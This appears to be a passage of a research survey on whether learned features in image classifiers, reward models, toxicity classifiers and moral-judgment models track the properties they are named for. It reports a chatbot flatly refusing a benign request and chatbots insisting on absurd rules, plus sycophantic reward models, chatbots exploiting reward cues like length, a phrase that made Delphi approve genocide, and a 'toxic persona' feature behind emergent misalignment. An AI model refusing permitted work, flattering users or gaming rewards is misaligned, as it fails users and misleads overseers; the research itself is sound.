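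Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a larger image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced the overlap, because they couldn't control the overlap directly. They had to estimate it from how accurately another network could reconstruct the classifier's activations.

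On this account, the pattern an attacker adds is much like a lens flare. It looks like noise because it disturbs many features that are connected to the target only by sharing units with it. The disturbed features may still track real things, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why a network can learn from relabelled images, although they did not test this. They also accept that adversarial examples may have other causes.

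### Agreement between methods

The fact that an attack on one network often fools others looks like just the kind of agreement Buckner wanted. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether it extends to networks trained in different ways. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that don't use labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image.
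- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion trains it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues used networks trained on labels to make two sets of images, one with only robust features and the other with only fragile ones. They trained networks on each set by all four methods, then added a simple classifier to each network to test how well it could predict the labels. They divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary images and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the fragile ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Guessing would give a ratio of at least 0.1 on CIFAR-10, so the fragile features were of little use under the worst method.

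Likewise, attacks usually worked on other networks trained on labels, even those with a different design, but often failed on networks trained by another method, even those with the same design. Much of the earlier agreement may therefore have come from the shared training method.

Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, comparable to a meaningless mark planted in the training images to trigger a label. Their result is the best evidence that the features are artifacts, but it isn't conclusive. Learning a very faint pattern does little to help a model fill in missing patches, even if the pattern is really there, just as a person would learn little from plumage that only birds can see. But fragile features from the three other methods did not carry over well either. If the patterns were really in the animals, we might expect models trained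 by different methods to learn more of the same ones.

Crawford and colleagues used a narrower kind of agreement, among copies of one network, to separate two kinds of attack. They trained four more copies that differed only in their random starting values, and measured how much an altered image changed the copies' answers. If the answers changed a lot, the attack had probably used features of the data, but if they hardly changed, it had exploited a "bug", a blind spot of the original network.

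The bugs were easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made altered images that fooled one network but not its copies, then applied the mild flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The network returned to the original label for 85.7% of these images, compared with 4.5% of images from an ordinary attack. When they trained a network on such images with the wrong labels, it did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Bugs are therefore not predictive features and should not count towards a failure rate. The weakest attacks often produced bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used features of the data.

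But a feature that all the copies share could still be an artifact of their common design and training, just as five cameras with the same lens will all produce the same flare.

### When the images change

Fragile features may also cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was wrong and the adversarially trained one right on about 3% to 5% of the photographs, depending on the networks compared. Zhang and colleagues attribute these mistakes to fragile patterns that point to the wrong label. For an ordinary ResNet-50, there were 2,140 such photographs, and it classified 31.8% of them correctly when the finest detail was filtered out.

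That recovery is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang and colleagues had picked the photographs because the network got them wrong, and almost any small change will correct some narrow mistakes. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from the list but added 873 others. Two imperfect networks will also always disagree about some photographs, whatever features they use.

In a more informative test, they moved the fine detail of a misclassified photograph onto one that the network had classified correctly. The network then gave the second photograph the first one's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, which is little more than chance with 1,000 classes. Whatever had misled the network did not work without the rest of the original photograph. The lists of affected photographs also differed greatly between network designs, with an overlap typically below 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no photographs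 in common) to 1 (identical lists). The mistakes therefore depend heavily on the network as well as on the photograph.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on microscope images of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They did not try relabelling by a fixed rule, so some visible information may have helped the networks.

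When Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, these networks did only slightly better than guessing, except on the pneumonia X-rays. Networks with access to all the features also did worse. On the unaltered tissue images, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one scored 76.08%. On the degraded images, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%.

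This is evidence against the claim that most of these features track the disease or the type of tissue. But it does not show that they are artifacts, because blurring also removes small, real details of the tissue from the image.

Buckner's test of intervention might be more informative, but all these experiments changed only the pixels, not the animal in the photograph. A better experiment would be to change the animal itself, for example by trimming its whiskers or dyeing its fur, and photograph it again with several cameras. If a fragile feature changed with the animal but stayed the same across cameras, it would be more like the bird's plumage than the lens flare.

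## Learned features for good answers, toxicity and right and wrong

Researchers who doubt a moral label have little to check it against except other people's judgments, and the same is largely true of labels such as "good answer" and "toxic". Networks trained on such judgments also learn shortcuts. The evidence is most detailed for labels of answer quality, which are further from morality than toxicity labels.

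### Answer quality

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a network that scores answers for quality. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores, R₁ and R₂, into the chance that people prefer the first answer:

P(people prefer answer 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

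If the first answer scores one point higher, the chance that a rater prefers it is 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. The score is a predictive feature named for quality, but the chatbot will pick up any cue that raises it, including cues that don't make answers better.

The best-known cue is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reward models to train chatbots on general questions, technical questions and conversations. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the improvement in reward remained for general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

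They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

On the general questions, a chatbot trained with this formula beat the original chatbot in 56% of comparisons, while one trained with the learned reward model beat it in 58%. For conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models imitating human raters judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers. But length alone does not explain the wins, because the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot won only 48% of the time, despite being longer than the answers from the chatbot trained with the formula.

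The reward model for general questions agreed with people's choices 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data so that people preferred longer answers no more often than shorter ones, agreement fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to the data halved the correlation between score and length without reducing agreement, so the model could also learn to use something other than length.

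Developers have since tried to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of about the same length, and then with a wordier version of the correct one. An older model, DeBERTa, favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones gave it a lower score, sometimes lower than that of the shorter, incorrect answer.

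All five models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. The models even ranked a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it was hedged.

To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues added an answer suggested by the user to each question. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so there was no good reason for it to defer to the user. The table shows how often each model favored the user's answer.

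| Reward model | User's answer wrong | User's answer right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The researchers then tried to remove each bias from inside the models. For hedging, they averaged a model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction, p. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

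new h = h − (p · h) p.

This reduced the penalty for hedging, and a similar edit reduced the effects of length. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. But the method failed for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The direction for agreement apparently also carried information that the models needed to judge answers.

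These tests check reward models against correct answers, but many questions have no single correct answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) instead compared reward models' judgments with people's. A language model rewrote answers to be longer, more like a list, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

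Four reward models disagreed with the majority of these people in 39.4% of cases on average. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since individual people also differ from the majority, so the direction of the errors is more informative than their rate. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the models were more likely to prefer it (+0.36).

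The training data explains part of this. In a sample of it, when only one of two answers was structured as a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance that the models seem to have amplified. The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, but chatbots asked to act as judges favoured them about 75% to 85% of the time.

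Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each training run four times. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both changes.

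Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. During training, a chatbot starts to produce answers unlike those in the test, and the reward model may misjudge them. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. This matters for claims about tracking because a feature can match people's preferences on existing answers and stop doing so once a chatbot is trained to maximise it.

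Even the tests of reward models contain strong surface cues. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their automated search for surface patterns on RewardBench2, which pairs preferred answers with rejected ones. In the safety section, one pattern combined a request for personal information with a refusal phrase. Every matching answer in their check was a preferred one, and the odds ratio was 161. They describe this as a finding about apologetic refusals, but words of apology alone had an odds ratio of 25.5.

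A refusal is often the right response to a request for someone's personal information, so this cue may be as legitimate as "superb" in a film review. The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" is harder to defend as a cue. It was associated with the preferred answer in mathematics, with an odds ratio of 22.7, but its presence doesn't show whether the solution is correct.

In another part of the test, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected. Ravuru and Srivastava present their length results as support for Singhal and colleagues, but the association is in the opposite direction. They also did not test any reward model on these cues, so the results describe only the dataset.

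### Toxicity

Toxicity is closer to morality than answer quality is, because calling a comment toxic usually implies that its writer should not have posted it. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) calls language toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave the conversation.

Much of the research on toxicity uses 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a discussion platform that closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), at least ten people rated each comment, and the label is the share who called it toxic. Raters called comments about some groups of people toxic more often than comments about others, so a network can use the mention of a group to predict toxicity.

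Researchers usually test for this by dividing the comments into 16 groups, according to which of eight identities they mention and whether they are toxic. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shifts, a small language model classified 92.2% of the comments correctly on average but only 56.0% in its worst group. Training that concentrated on the worst group raised accuracy there to 70.0%.

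Ravuru and Srivastava searched this dataset for cues without using the identity labels. Six of the ten cues they kept contained names of demographic groups, such as religious or racial terms, and together covered six of the eight identities. A seventh concerned social issues such as racism and sexism. The other three were insults such as "idiot", interjections and frequent use of "you".

They then had a language model rewrite comments to remove the cues without changing whether the comments were toxic. Removing religious terms lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43.0 percentage points, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49.4, and removing insults by 66.8. A reviewer who checked 50 of the rewritten comments agreed that 49 had kept their label. As in their inference test, these drops are only upper limits on the effect of each cue. A comment can also become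 milder and still count as toxic, so a lower probability would be reasonable in that case.

The table compares BERT with RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design but learned from much more text in pretraining, the stage before a model learns a particular task. It includes their overall accuracy on HANS, the language inference test in which word overlap is misleading.

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
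| HANS | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Toxicity, worst group | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Toxicity, worst group, after retraining the last layer | 71.8% | 72.1% |

BERT's average accuracy on toxicity was 92.6%, which almost entirely hid the poor result in its worst group. Stronger pretraining helped a lot on HANS but not with toxicity. This is probably because better knowledge of English is enough to tell that "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not mean that the lawyer saw the doctor, but it doesn't stop a network from relying on a correlation between identity and toxicity that holds in its training comments.

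In an appendix, Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining may make a network absorb demographic shortcuts more deeply. Their measurements don't support this, since removing the cues affected both networks almost equally. Removing religious terms, for example, caused a drop of 43.0 points in BERT and 42.6 in RoBERTa. Two networks are also too few to establish a trend.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised both networks' scores to about 72%. Ravuru and Srivastava formed the balanced groups from the cues they had found, and BERT did slightly better than the 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled identities. As with Waterbirds, the networks had evidently learned more about the right property than their original answers showed. BERT's average accuracy fell by less than two points.

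But identity terms can help a network detect toxicity. An attack on Muslims usually has to mention them, so a network that ignores the word "Muslims" will miss some attacks. Ravuru and Srivastava saw this trade-off when they used another training method to suppress their cues. For all eight identities, the network was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than when they suppressed a list of insults instead.

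The labels also depend on who provides them. Goyal and colleagues had three groups of Americans rate the same comments: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who identified as neither. The groups' ratings differed significantly on comments related to identity. A network trained on one group's labels can therefore give ratings that another group considers wrong.

Goyal and colleagues define toxic language as language that tends to drive people away. On this definition, readers' reactions are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a good sample of readers can measure toxicity directly, and the label is still fairly close to the property it names. Moral realists would not accept the same account of wrongness, because they hold that an act can be wrong even if nobody objects to it.

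### Early claims about moral features

Three projects from 2020 to 2022 shaped the debate about whether networks can learn morality. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. For everyday morality, a network predicted whether people would call something the narrator had done clearly wrong. A large version of RoBERTa was right 90.4% of the time on the ordinary test and 63.4% on a harder one. The researchers had filtered the harder test to keep examples that networks tended to get wrong, which accounts for some of the drop. The rest may come from cues that worked only on the easier examples.

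Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly about everyday situations. They reported that people accepted 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger model without this training. Delphi rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. But its answers also depended on pleasant wording, which its high score on typical cases didn't reveal. When the researchers put it online, users found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make it rate genocide as acceptable.

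In *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2022) studied a network's internal representations rather than its answers. They used a version of BERT to turn phrases about actions into lists of numbers, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the phrases varied most, which they called the moral direction. Actions that people approve of tended to lie at one end and actions they condemn at the other.

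The direction may track pleasantness rather than morality. Words for approved actions, such as "love" and "help", are also more pleasant than words for condemned ones, such as "kill" and "steal", so a direction for pleasantness would sort most of these phrases the same way. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) tested the approach across languages in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* and found that models encoded different moral leanings in different languages, but that these did not necessarily match differences between the cultures. The match should have been better if the direction tracked what speakers of each language believe.

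Critics of Delphi objected mainly to its training data. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argued that the project blurred the difference between describing people's moral judgments and saying what is right. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir, 2022) tested Delphi with questions based on psychologists' surveys of moral values. It concluded that, despite some inconsistencies, Delphi's answers tended to reflect the values of the demographic groups whose judgments it was trained on.

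The criticism applies to every dataset in this area. A reward model's label records which answer someone chose, a toxicity label records how many raters objected, and an ETHICS label records a verdict that raters largely agreed on. Training can only push a network towards predicting these labels. A network might predict them by representing what makes acts wrong, if anything does, but it could predict them equally well by representing what people like the raters tend to say.

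Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, accept this and see it as a strength. They treat morality as a social construction that language models learn along with the rest of language. If a model like Delphi rated helping a friend spread fake news as acceptable, most researchers would correct it, but Pock and colleagues suggest that the answer may reflect a moral outlook that exists in society. On their view, the same output can be both a mistake about right and wrong and an accurate report of what some people think. The label only records what the raters thought, so we can't tell from it which of these matters.

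### What current verdicts depend on

Chatbots have improved enough since Delphi to change some sceptics' minds. The philosopher Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, recalls thinking until about 2022 that building moral competence into machines was mostly a waste of time. Lazar now thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Lazar defines moral competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on moral reasons, and does not assume that every dilemma has an objectively right answer.

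Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Such ratings need care because fluent, confident text can win approval whatever its content, as it can with reward models. But the columnist is a skilled writer too, so style alone is unlikely to explain the result.

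A stronger test checks whether a model picks out the facts that matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Lazar, ran two such experiments in *Discerning What Matters*. They compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five skills:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case
- judging how much each feature matters
- explaining why it matters
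- reaching a coherent verdict
- noticing when important information is missing

In the first experiment, which used the kind of short moral stories common in earlier research, the models generally did better than ordinary people. The second experiment used newly written cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people.

The usual stories contain little that is morally irrelevant, so almost anything a model mentions will seem perceptive. Similarly, a classifier that cannot tell objects from backgrounds will still do well on photographs in which the object fills the frame. The second experiment shows that good results on standard cases do not guarantee good results on other cases. It does not show that the models' success in the first experiment was a shortcut, because finding a relevant fact in a long description is a separate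 skill from understanding it.

Other studies change only the wording, not the facts. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models and people the same dilemmas. They worded some questions so that "yes" meant taking an action, and others so that "yes" meant not taking it. Most models leaned towards "no" in both versions, so their advice could reverse with the wording. People did not show this bias. The models were also more reluctant than people to endorse an action that causes harm when doing nothing would cause harm too.

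When the researchers compared versions of one model, these biases seemed to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, not from the text it first learned from. Reward models are often part of that training, but the experiment does not show that they caused the biases.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) revisited earlier studies in which models chose whom a self-driving car should save. They found that the choices depended on something even more superficial, the way the options were presented. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could be enough to alter the models' choices. Oh and Demberg concluded that the earlier findings about models' moral preferences did not hold.

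A model that is sensitive to wording may still have moral features. People's moral judgments also depend on presentation, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order of the cases affected even professional philosophers. A model may represent the relevant facts well but also have a bias towards answering "no". Labels also tend to have the largest effect in close dilemmas, where a small bias is enough to change the answer. These experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the biases may be weaker in today's models.

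Lazar's group argues that teaching chatbots to follow their own rules also makes them insist that users follow rules, even absurd or unjust ones. Such a chatbot would be responding to whether something breaks a rule rather than, as it should, to whether it is wrong. Most tests would not separate the two, because they usually go together. Lazar reports that when asked to find people seeking advice about how to get around unjust rules, OpenAI's Codex flatly refused, while Anthropic's Claude explained its concerns and then helped. This is one researcher's experience, but it suggests that the shortcut is not inevitable.

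### Looking for moral features inside a model

To find out which internal feature produced a model's verdicts, researchers need to change the feature and see what happens, because they cannot tell from the verdicts alone. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study of why a model trained to give bad advice on one subject starts behaving badly on others.

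The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and reducing it in the retrained version improved the answers.

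This is good evidence of causal reliance, but the feature's name could mislead. In ordinary text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so it seems to track a kind of speaker. Someone who had only seen its effect on harmful answers might have named it "wrongness". A speech condemning a murder describes the same wrong act as a speech boasting of it, but only the boast sounds like a villain. This is not a criticism of the experiment, which did not aim to find a feature for wrongness.

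Nobody seems to have carried out a census of moral features like the one that judged 5,000 pairs of classes and units for ImageNet. The studies of moral verdicts test whole models, and the studies of internal features usually examine a few directions that the researchers chose because they looked interesting. Neither gives the share of predictive moral features that fail to track their named property. A useful census would need at least these steps:

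1. Choose several models and a rule for selecting features, such as the 1,000 that best predict moral verdicts on new cases, before looking at what the features respond to.
2. Write pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant fact, such as whether someone consented, but have almost the same wording.
3. Write other pairs that describe the same facts in different words, with pleasant or unpleasant language, in a different order or in another language.
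4. Measure whether each feature changes with the facts and stays the same when only the wording changes.
5. Increase and reduce the feature inside the model, to see whether the model's verdicts rely on it.
6. Repeat the search with other methods, so that a pattern produced by one method can count as a possible processing artifact.

The hardest part would be deciding which facts are relevant. Crowd workers could easily agree that a bird feeder is not part of a hummingbird, but people disagree about whether causing a death is worse than allowing one. A feature that responds to this difference would be core on many people's moral views but spurious to a strict utilitarian, who thinks only consequences matter. The census could report a separate failure rate for each moral view, or include only facts that nearly everyone considers relevant. Either way, its standard would again come from people's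 judgments, which leaves open whether a feature that tracks those judgments also tracks morality.

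## What the failure counts can and cannot be combined into

The failure counts from the studies above cannot be combined into a single rate, because the studies counted different things and selected them in different ways. The table lists the main counts alongside three well-known cases for which nobody has a rate. The last column gives the outcome for the features that did not track the property they were named for.

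| Source | What they counted | Test for a miss | Rate | What the misses tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10,000 pairs of a class and a component | The cue alone can trigger the label | 3.2% | Another real property |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 classes | The class has at least one such component | 23.3% | Another real property |
| *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* | 5,000 pairs of a class and a unit | The unit responds to something other than the object | 12.6% | Another real property |
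| *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* | 1,000 classes | The class has at least one such unit | 35.7% | Another real property |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Ten inference cues, in RoBERTa | Removing the cue lowers the label's probability | 60% | Another real property (wording) |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Ten inference cues, in BERT | Same | 90% | Another real property (wording) |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Ten toxicity cues, in either network | Same, leaving out insults | At most 90% | Another real property (often the group mentioned) |
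| Zech and colleagues | One pneumonia network | Accuracy falls at a new hospital | None | Another real property (the hospital) |
| Burgert and colleagues | Reliance on texture | Disputed | None | Part of the object |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Faint pixel patterns, as a group | Disputed | None | Unknown, possibly processing artifacts |

The rates run from about 3% to 90%. The 3.2% and 23.3% figures describe the same 322 components, and the second is higher only because a whole class counts if even one of its components is bad. Both networks relied on all ten toxicity cues, but one cue consists of insults, which help make a comment toxic. The table leaves out the film-review cues because relying on words like "superb" would not be a miss.

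### Choosing what to count

Every weighted sum of a network's units is a feature, so the number of features has no limit. Anyone who wants to calculate a percentage first has to decide which features to include.

Counting only single units doesn't solve the problem, because several units can respond to the same thing. Neuhaus and colleagues re-examined the five units that the earlier census had used for the class "badger" and found that all five responded to almost the same thing. Three of them had the same five top-ranked photographs. The census counted these units as five core features, though it might be fairer to count them as one. Suppose that four of a class's units respond to a bird and the fifth to a feeder. The spurious share is then 20% if we count units, but 50% if we count the things they respond to.

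The text results depend even more on the choice of denominator. The nine inference cues that BERT relied on are 90% of the ten that Ravuru and Srivastava selected, but 5% of their 172 distinct candidates and 1.4% of their 625 original proposals. The two lower figures are minimums, since nobody tested whether BERT relied on the unselected cues.

The 90% is also high partly because Ravuru and Srivastava looked for surface patterns and favoured the ones that best predicted a label. It measures how often BERT used strong, suspicious cues, not what share of BERT's features are shortcuts.

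The ImageNet census probably has the opposite bias, because its selection rule favoured units that respond to something in nearly every photograph of a class, such as the bird itself, over units that respond to something in only some of them, such as a feeder.

### Who decides what is core

The census also depended on close votes. Four of the five units for the class "groom" responded to much the same thing, yet the crowd workers judged three of them spurious and one core. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, three of these four verdicts were three-to-two votes, so a single worker could have reversed any of those three.

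Random errors like these should partly cancel out over 5,000 pairs, but differences in definition will not. A researcher who calls a cue spurious only when it fails to generalize may accept the chest tube as a sign of a collapsed lung, while one who requires a causal connection will reject it, so their two rates would still differ with more judges.

### Famous failures and a legend

Most well-known cases became well known because a network failed. When a network learns the right property, researchers seldom have a reason to write a paper about it. Researchers also designed some of the standard datasets, such as Waterbirds and HANS, to cause failures, so high error rates on them do not measure how often networks fail on ordinary data.

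*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* investigates one famous case and concludes that it is probably folklore. In the usual story, the army trained an early neural network to spot tanks among trees. It seemed to work until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken at a different time of day or, in other versions, in different weather. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from 1992 that already calls the story a "legend".

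The computer scientist Ed Fredkin later claimed to be the source of the tank story. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, decades earlier, about a network that could detect tanks, and pointing out that the picture with tanks was sunny and the one without was cloudy. If he remembered correctly, the network was real, but its reliance on brightness was a suggestion from the audience that may never have been tested.

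Anyone who estimated a failure rate from the examples that researchers like to repeat would probably have counted the legend, though it is no reason to doubt the documented cases.

### Laudan's list and random samples

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about failed scientific theories. Scientific realists think that successful theories are probably at least roughly true. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied that the history of science is full of theories that succeeded for a time but turned out to be false, such as the caloric theory, which treated heat as a substance. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, quote Laudan's estimate that for every successful past theory we still accept, there are "half a dozen" that we now reject, which would make about six in seven false. The argument that usually follows is the pessimistic induction, described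 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, which says that if most successful theories of the past were false, today's are probably false too.

Mizrahi (2012), in *The Pessimistic Induction*, argues that this generalization is fallacious. A blog post on the paper, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), quotes its main complaint that Laudan's examples were "cherry-picked" to argue against realism. Other critics add that his list comes mostly from the distant past and neglects the much larger number of recent theories, many of which have survived.

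The same objection would apply if someone used the review of shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues to estimate a rate. They collected failures from many areas to argue that these were symptoms of one underlying problem. The cases suit that purpose well, but they are not a sample of what networks learn.

A list of failures can also serve as a set of counterexamples. Mizrahi argues that Laudan's list fails in this role too, when used against the claim that success is a reliable mark of truth. This seems right, because a reliable mark can have exceptions. To show that it is unreliable, we would need to compare the number of exceptions with the total number of successes.

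Mizrahi proposes choosing theories at random. This prevents cherry-picking, but Magnus and Callender raise two problems that it does not solve. First, there is no neutral way to count theories. Newtonian mechanics changed over time and differed between physicists, so it could count as one theory or as dozens. Second, a mature science contains the theories it does largely because they succeeded, so even a random sample of them is already selected for success. They also quote Peter Lewis, who thought that only a thorough survey of past theories, both true and false, successful and unsuccessful, would be enough, and noted that nobody had attempted one.

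Learned features have the same counting problem, but they are much easier to sample. Historians have no complete list of past theories, whereas a program can list every unit in a network and run the network again on new inputs. A random sample of features could work like this:

1. Draw a few hundred networks at random from a public collection, without checking first whether anyone has reported a failure in them.
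2. Fix the unit of counting in advance, for example single units, and draw ten at random from each network.
3. Keep the features that predict some label on held-out data, and name each one after the label it predicts best.
4. Change the named property and its usual surroundings one at a time, and record which change the feature follows.
5. Give unclear cases to several judges who do not know what the other judges decided, and publish the votes.
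6. Repeat the study with another unit of counting, and report the rates separately.

If 12% of 1,000 features missed their named property, the margin of error would be about two percentage points if the features were independent. But features from one network share its design and training data, so if all 1,000 came from one network, we would learn mostly about that network. Sampling ten features from each of a hundred networks would be more informative, provided that the hundred were not slightly altered copies of a few popular ones.

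### Why the rate is not a constant of learning

Even a perfect sample would give a failure rate only for the kinds of network and task it covered. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* lists a similar objection to Laudan's argument: past theories differ from current ones in ways that matter. The counts in the table come from ResNet-50, BERT and RoBERTa, whose designs all date from 2019 or earlier.

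Both ImageNet counts also used adversarially trained networks, which seem to depend on spurious features more than ordinary networks do. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* reports this for ResNets. Neuhaus and colleagues tested how well networks could tell pictures of an object from pictures showing only the spurious feature. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.851, and their adversarially trained network scored 0.630. They had used the adversarially trained network to find the spurious-feature pictures, which puts it at a disadvantage. But the adversarially trained network from the earlier census, which they did not use to choose the pictures, scored only 0.651.

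A more general reason is that networks do not choose features by predictiveness alone. They also prefer simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) showed that networks prefer features with a linear relation to the label over features that need more complicated processing. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi et al., 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which features a network uses. Predictivity is how often a feature points to the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

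They made artificial data with two features. The core feature pointed to the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so no more often than that. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling it up. Then they measured

bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − ideal classifier's reliance on it,

where reliance means how closely the decisions follow the shortcut, minus how closely they follow the core feature. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature, they relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while purely linear ones had little.

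Hermann and colleagues also worked out which feature has more influence in a simplified network with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's availability, and let μ measure how far apart the two labels lie on that feature, so that a higher μ means higher predictivity. The feature with the larger value of

a × μ

has more influence. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore wins once it is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

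Availability may help to explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. A background usually takes up more of a photograph than the object does. On Waterbirds, shrinking the visible background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds on the wrong background, even though the background was still just as predictive.

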